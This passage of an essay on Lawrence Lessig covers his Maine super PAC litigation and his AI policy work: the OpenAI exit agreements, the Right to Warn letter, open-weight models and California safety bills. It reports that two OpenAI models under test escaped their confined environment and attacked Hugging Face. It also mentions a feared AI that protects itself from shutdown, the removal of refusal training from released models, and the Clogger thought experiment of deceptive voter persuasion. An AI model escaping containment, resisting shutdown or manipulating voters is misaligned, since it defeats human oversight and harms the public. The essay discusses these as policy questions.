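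Lessig had said he wanted the question settled, either way, before it decided a close election, and the ruling settled it. The case was still an odd one for him, because he had sued in the name of equal citizens for the right of a few hundred electors to ignore the voters who chose them.

### The Maine super PAC case

Lessig's current campaign is against super PACs themselves. He blames them on *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, which a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, decided in 2010 and the Supreme Court has never reviewed. David Sentelle, the judge who had taken Lessig's side in the *Eldred* appeal, wrote the opinion. Most people instead blame *Citizens United v. FEC*, decided two months earlier, in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on independent election spending by companies and unions. Lessig told Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* in October 2026 that there is "zero chance"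 of the present Court overturning *Citizens United*.

Sentelle reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate, neither can a gift to a group that only spends independently. Lessig calls this a logical mistake in *If not now, when?* (2026). On the Court's theory, independent spending does not corrupt because the law keeps the spender and the candidate from coordinating. No such rule keeps the candidate from coordinating with the group's donors. In Maine, for example, an individual could give a legislative candidate at most $475 for a general election, according to Fortune's *Super PAC contribution limits approved by Maine voters* (2024). The same person could discuss a $100,000 gift with the candidate and then send it to a super PAC that supported only that candidate. Trading that gift for a vote would still be a crime, but such bargains are hard to prove, which is why legislatures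 limit direct contributions.

Equal Citizens first tried to put a limit on PAC contributions to voters in Massachusetts in 2022, but the attorney general refused to certify the question because she thought the limit was probably unconstitutional. Maine has no such check, and in 2023 an organiser there, Cara McCormick, took up Lessig's theory. The Nation covered her effort and reported that reformers disagreed over whether to risk a national test case or work for state and local reforms. In November 2024 almost 75 per cent of Maine voters approved a limit of $5,000 a year on contributions to any one PAC for independent spending in state and local elections.

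Two conservative PACs sued the next month. On 15 July 2025, in *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*, a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the District of Maine permanently blocked the limit. She reasoned that a contribution to a super PAC is one step further from the candidate than the super PAC's own spending, so it must pose even less danger of corruption. Every federal appeals court to consider the question had agreed. She accepted for the sake of argument that such a contribution could form part of a bribe, but ruled that *Citizens United* still forbade the limit. Lessig has since overstated her position, writing that she was the first federal judge to acknowledge that these contributions do corrupt.

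Dependence corruption is only a secondary argument in the case. The defenders' main argument is about bribery, the kind of corruption Lessig had spent years telling audiences was not the real problem. Their lawyers also argued that the First Amendment, as the Framers understood it, lets a state prevent improper dependence. They admitted making this argument mainly to preserve it for higher courts, and the District Court declined to decide it. Equal Citizens (2026) raised the Framers again in its reply brief on appeal.

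The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 29 July 2026. Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, argued for Equal Citizens. *Federal appeals court hears Maine test case on regulating super PACs* (Davis, 2026) reported that Judge Ojetta Rogeriee Thompson asked whether a million-dollar gift to a super PAC devoted to one candidate did not at least look corrupt. Judge Seth Aframe accepted that super PACs may spend without limit, but wondered whether they had a right to get the money from one person instead of a thousand. According to CommonWealth Beacon's *Appeals court judges seem open to Maine limits on super PAC contributions*, Charles Miller, for the PACs, answered that only money under a candidate's actual control can corrupt in the sense the Constitution recognises, and that the rest is "simply influence and access".

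A month before the hearing, the Supreme Court had made Lessig's task harder. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*, it voted six to three to strike down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, overturning a 2001 precedent (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Strikes Down Limits on Political Party Coordinated Expenditures*, 2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion mentioned in passing that super PACs have a right "to receive and spend unlimited money". Miller told the First Circuit that this settled the matter. Lessig wrote to the judges that Miller was again confusing contributions with expenditures. He has a point, since the case was about party spending and the remark was not needed to decide it. But the remark is a bad sign for Lessig's strategy, which aims to reach the same justices.

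The First Circuit had not ruled by 9 October 2026. If it upholds the limit, its decision will conflict with *SpeechNow*, and the Supreme Court will very probably take the case. If it does not, Lessig will have to ask the Court to hear an appeal, and it refuses the great majority of such requests. He told the Sun Journal that he expects to win, and that the reasoning would also revive the federal limit on gifts to super PACs in time for the 2028 election.

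## AI whistleblowers, open models and safety law (2023 to 2026)

Lessig was still campaigning on election spending when he began to write about AI, and at first he treated it as another threat to elections. In June 2023 he and Archon Fung, a Harvard political scientist, published a thought experiment about Clogger, a campaign system whose only goal is to get one candidate elected. Clogger would write a different message for each voter and use the voter's reactions to make later messages more persuasive. Its goal would not require the messages to be true, or to mention politics if distracting the other side's supporters worked better. Rival campaigns would need a similar system, and the candidate with the better software would win. Lessig and Fung wanted stronger privacy laws, since Clogger could not tailor its messages without personal data.

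An American law against a system like Clogger would have to comply with the First Amendment. Lessig had argued in 2021 that the amendment does not protect "replicants", his name for programs that choose what to say in ways no person could have planned. On that view, a legislature could restrict Clogger's messages but not those written by a human speechwriter.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

Lessig had represented the whistleblower Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents in 2021 about harm caused by the company's products. In May 2024 he also offered to represent Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just left OpenAI.

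Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for two years, mostly forecasting how AI would develop. He resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people across most kinds of work. On 11 May he confirmed online that he had refused to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI. He expected the refusal to cost him the equity he had already earned, worth about $1.7 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

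Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published an account of the agreements. Departing staff had to promise never to disparage the company, and they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose vested equity. This had apparently been OpenAI's practice since 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. More than 500 people may have signed.

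OpenAI backed down almost at once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, but Vox then reported that Altman and other senior leaders had signed off on it. OpenAI told former staff that their equity was safe whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement terms from future agreements and to release most people from existing ones.

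Lessig offered Kokotajlo free help after the Vox story, and Kokotajlo recommended him to others. Within a week in June, the number of former OpenAI employees Lessig represented rose from ten to fifteen. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that vested options count as wages under California law. An employer cannot withhold wages until the worker signs a new contract, so OpenAI could not make Kokotajlo promise silence to keep equity he already owned.

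No court tested this argument. It was probably a good one, but it covered only part of the problem. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, which had nothing to do with his equity. People who had signed the exit agreement would have needed another argument to escape its restrictions. Lessig said he was examining "every legal option", including a lawsuit against OpenAI. Kokotajlo and Piper deserve most of the credit for saving the equity, since the company had conceded the point before Lessig had done much. The remaining problem was that Lessig's clients did not know what they could safely say.

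### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. Lessig represented the group. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes. Much of what worried them was legal. They asked AI companies to accept four commitments:

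- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding equity.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the company's board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- Staff could also discuss risks in public, provided they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

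The last of these is the most demanding for a company, since an employee would judge both the danger and whether the other channels had failed. Lessig compared the right to warn to fire alarms in schools. Schools tolerate false alarms because a missed fire is much worse, but a mistaken warning from an employee could also reveal a company's confidential information.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline. When the hosts of the *Hard Fork* podcast pressed Kokotajlo for examples of recklessness, he struggled to give any, partly because of his confidentiality agreement. He added that anyone could understand the danger of AGI from public information. That may be true of the general danger, but it weakens the case for disclosing secrets. The letter needed examples of what only insiders can know, such as whether a company had skipped a safety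 test it had promised to run.

In July 2024 some of the signatories' colleagues filed a whistleblower complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. AIWI found no public record of any action on the complaint, but five senators wrote to Altman about it.

### The brief in Musk v. OpenAI

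In April 2025 Lessig asked a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to accept an amicus brief on behalf of twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, was suing it for abandoning its mission. By then OpenAI had a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and was planning to restructure. The former employees argued that OpenAI had used its nonprofit mission to recruit people and should not be free to drop it.

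The twelve included Kokotajlo, and most had worked on safety or policy. Todor Markov, who had moved to the rival company Anthropic, used the strongest language. In a sworn declaration, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about the exit agreements, and described OpenAI's charter as a "smoke screen" for attracting idealists. In response to suspicion about his motives, Markov said that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he would lose money if Musk won (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*).

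Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief in a footnote, writing that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her. In *Eldred*, by contrast, Lessig had declined to give the justices facts when one of them asked.

The former employees still got part of what they wanted. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. Musk continued his $150 billion lawsuit, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

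### Open-weight models

In the summer of 2024, while representing clients who wanted AI companies to be more open about risk, Lessig argued that the companies should be less open with their models. An open-weight model is one whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and modify. Meta had released its Llama models this way, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the future had to be open source.

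Lessig disagreed in an essay for The Economist that July. He accepted that people learn from studying a model's weights but thought this benefit had to be set against the risk of misuse, which grows with the model's abilities. "At some point, that risk is clearly too great," he wrote in a passage that appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*.

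In an interview with Transformer, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, Lessig compared releasing a model to giving away a bomb that nobody may be able to defuse. Users can easily remove the training that makes a released model refuse dangerous requests. He thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, but was less sure about later ones. He particularly feared a system instructed to protect itself from anyone trying to turn it off.

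Defenders of open models often argue that open software is more secure because more people can find its faults. Lessig called this "obviously fallacious" when applied to AI, since nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. The comparison is limited because a language model, unlike a bomb, has thousands of uses. Lessig granted that poor countries may get access to AI only through open projects. He also named safeguards that might change his mind: switches built into computer chips that could shut down a dangerous model, guardrails that users cannot remove, and better methods of controlling AI.

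Lessig co-founded Creative Commons and had sat on the boards of the Free Software Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, so these views sound odd coming from him. He told Transformer that a person can believe in GNU/Linux, the free operating system, without wanting every risk "open to the world to exploit". The reply is fair, if limited, because he had never said that everything should be open, and freely licensed creative work such as a photograph can't be used to attack a power grid.

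Lessig's new position is harder to reconcile with *Code*, where he praised open-source software as a check on the state because users can remove controls that a government forces programmers to build in. Users can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model for the same reason. Lessig treated this ability as a danger in 2024, although he had seen it as a protection for liberty in 1999. The two views are compatible only if one person with a modified model can do far more harm than one person with a modified browser, which is an empirical question.

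Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes open models, thought the evidence was too weak. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), he argued that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce through less burdensome measures. He pointed out that others besides model developers can help prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA can check their customers. He also said that restrictions would deprive users of the benefits of having a model's weights, which let a hospital, for example, test the model for hidden faults, adapt it to its own work and run it without sending patients' records to the developer.

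Brooks warned that without open frontier models, everybody would rent their tools from a few companies, which he called "digital feudalism". Lessig had expressed a similar fear in *The Future of Ideas*, when cable companies threatened to become the gatekeepers of the internet.

Brooks conceded that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model if someone discovers its dangerous abilities after release. This is the best argument for Lessig's side, because waiting for proof of harm is much less sensible when a company can't recall the product. Brooks was willing to require independent tests before release and a written justification, which would catch some of these cases. Lessig never said how much risk is too much, which makes his position difficult to turn into law.

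In July 2026 the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models, chiefly because of Chinese competition, and Nvidia organised an industry letter defending them. OpenAI and Google signed it after a few days' hesitation, but Anthropic did not, according to Masnick's *ai safety* posts on the news site Techdirt.

### SB 1047

When the Economist essay appeared, California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, a bill that would have affected both open and closed models. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used computing power above a set threshold. Their developers would have had to test them for dangerous abilities, take precautions against "critical harms" such as helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and be able to shut them down. The bill would also have protected employees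 who reported safety problems.

On 7 August, Lessig signed a letter supporting the bill with Bengio, Hinton and Russell. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and emphasised how little it demanded. Companies would not need a licence or anyone's permission to train a model, they would assess their own risks, and they would not be automatically liable for a catastrophe. The four professors thought existing rules were stricter for sandwich shops than for AI systems that might kill large numbers of people. In response to the complaint that companies would leave California, they said the bill applied to anyone doing business there, wherever they were based.

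Investors and some researchers fought the bill. TIME reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had set up a website to help people write to legislators against it. LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also objected. Wiener made concessions to open-source developers. They would not have to shut down copies of their models that had left their control, and a heavily modified version would count as a new model.

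The legislature passed the bill in August. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who, like Lessig, specialises in technology, still doubted that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* he argued that people who feared rogue AI were mistaking software that sounds intelligent for intelligent software. He thought such rules were excessive for an AI that writes poetry, and expected start-ups to struggle with the paperwork. He also argued that a developer who releases open-source code cannot track every change to it or make sure that an off switch still works.

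The $100 million threshold would have exempted most start-ups and any program built only to write poetry. The open-source objection was stronger, even after the amendments, because a developer would still have had to take precautions against what others might do with its model. Events have gone against Lemley on rogue AI. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reported that in July 2026, two OpenAI models undergoing tests escaped their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was not catastrophic, but the models were acting on their own and the developers had not anticipated it.

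Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He wrote that a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, that a large one might be doing something harmless, and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. Lessig and his co-signatories had cited the bill's narrowness as a reason to pass it. Newsom's point about small models is correct, but it is at least as good an argument for a broader law as for having none.

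### Later laws

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill from Wiener that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees whose job is to manage the gravest risks if they report a danger that they reasonably believe exists, whether to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors. If the company then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason, and a court can order it to stop. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers.

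The law meets much of the letter's second demand but not its most contentious one, protection for employees who go to the press. It also does little to protect employees outside safety work who notice a problem.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would make restrictive agreements unenforceable against people who report AI risks in good faith, let them sue in open court instead of private arbitration, and award double back pay. AIWI lists the bill as still before Congress. In the January 2026 edition of an index that scores AI companies on safety, only Anthropic received full marks for stating that its agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety concerns, while Meta and xAI scored zero.

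In April 2025 Lessig and twenty others signed a letter, published by the nonprofit Fathom (2025), supporting a different kind of law, California's SB 813. Under the bill, the attorney general would have accredited private bodies of independent experts, civil society groups and industry leaders to write safety standards for AI. Developers that chose to submit to these standards would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The signatories thought private experts could keep up with the technology better than a government agency. The bill did not pass that year.

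SB 813 fits awkwardly with the letter of the previous August, which said the public could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments. A standards body that needs developers to sign up has a reason to please them, which is close to what Lessig calls dependence corruption in Congress. Accreditation by the attorney general was meant to guard against this, but whether it worked would have depended heavily on how willing the office was to withdraw it.

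### Harvard, deliberation and AI-shaming

In the autumn of 2025 Lessig taught a course on AI and national security law with Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard colleague. Zittrain helped plan it, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, taught several classes. Lessig divides the dangers of AI into "bad man" threats, in which people use it for something like a biological weapon or a huge fraud, and the "runaway" threat, in which humans lose control of the technology. The course covered how far three areas of law could cope with these threats: cybersecurity, lawful government surveillance, and the emergency powers officials use to prepare for and respond to a crisis.

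Lessig had compared AI to nuclear weapons when he argued against open weights, but he later stressed the limits of the comparison. He told Harvard Law Today that governments knew what nuclear weapons did and could tell who had them, whereas with AI "we don't know what the risks are". Private companies are also developing AI, which makes its spread harder to stop.

The attack on Hugging Face a few months later was a small example of the runaway threat, and it exposed the kind of legal gap the course was meant to find. Computer crime law generally depends on a person's intent, and no person had intended the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, chose not to take legal action but said American law would have to change.

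Lessig has also looked for ways AI could help democracy. *Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025) describes a town quarrelling over a zoning law. Residents insult each other on social media, but when they meet in person they start to listen and try out ideas together. Deb Roy, an MIT professor, co-founded Cortico, a nonprofit that runs community discussions, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. They and Lessig propose linking such conversations through compatible apps, with AI helping to organise what people say and humans staying in charge. This is almost the reverse of Clogger, which talks to each voter separately. The harder problem may be getting people to take part, since social media companies have spent years learning how to hold their attention.

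Lessig's latest writing on AI, *Against AI-shaming* (2026), published in November, criticises people who shame others for writing with AI, though he does not write with it himself. *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (Willison, 2026) reproduces his main argument, which is that important people have always had staff to write their speeches and articles, and everyone knows this and ignores it. Lessig asks why "ordinary people" should not have the same privilege. He thinks critics who want to shame the powerless for using AI should also shame the powerful for using staff.

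The comparison works well for a speech or a business letter, where readers care about the content and the signer takes responsibility for it. It works less well for a student's essay or a condolence letter, because the reader wants to know what the writer thinks or can do, and would mind a human ghostwriter too.

On 4 December 2026 Lessig followed it with *Against AI-Shaming v2*, on the rise of judicial opinions written by AI. Judges are a natural test of his argument, since many already sign opinions their law clerks drafted. But a clerk can remember why they wrote a paragraph the way they did and explain it if the judge asks.
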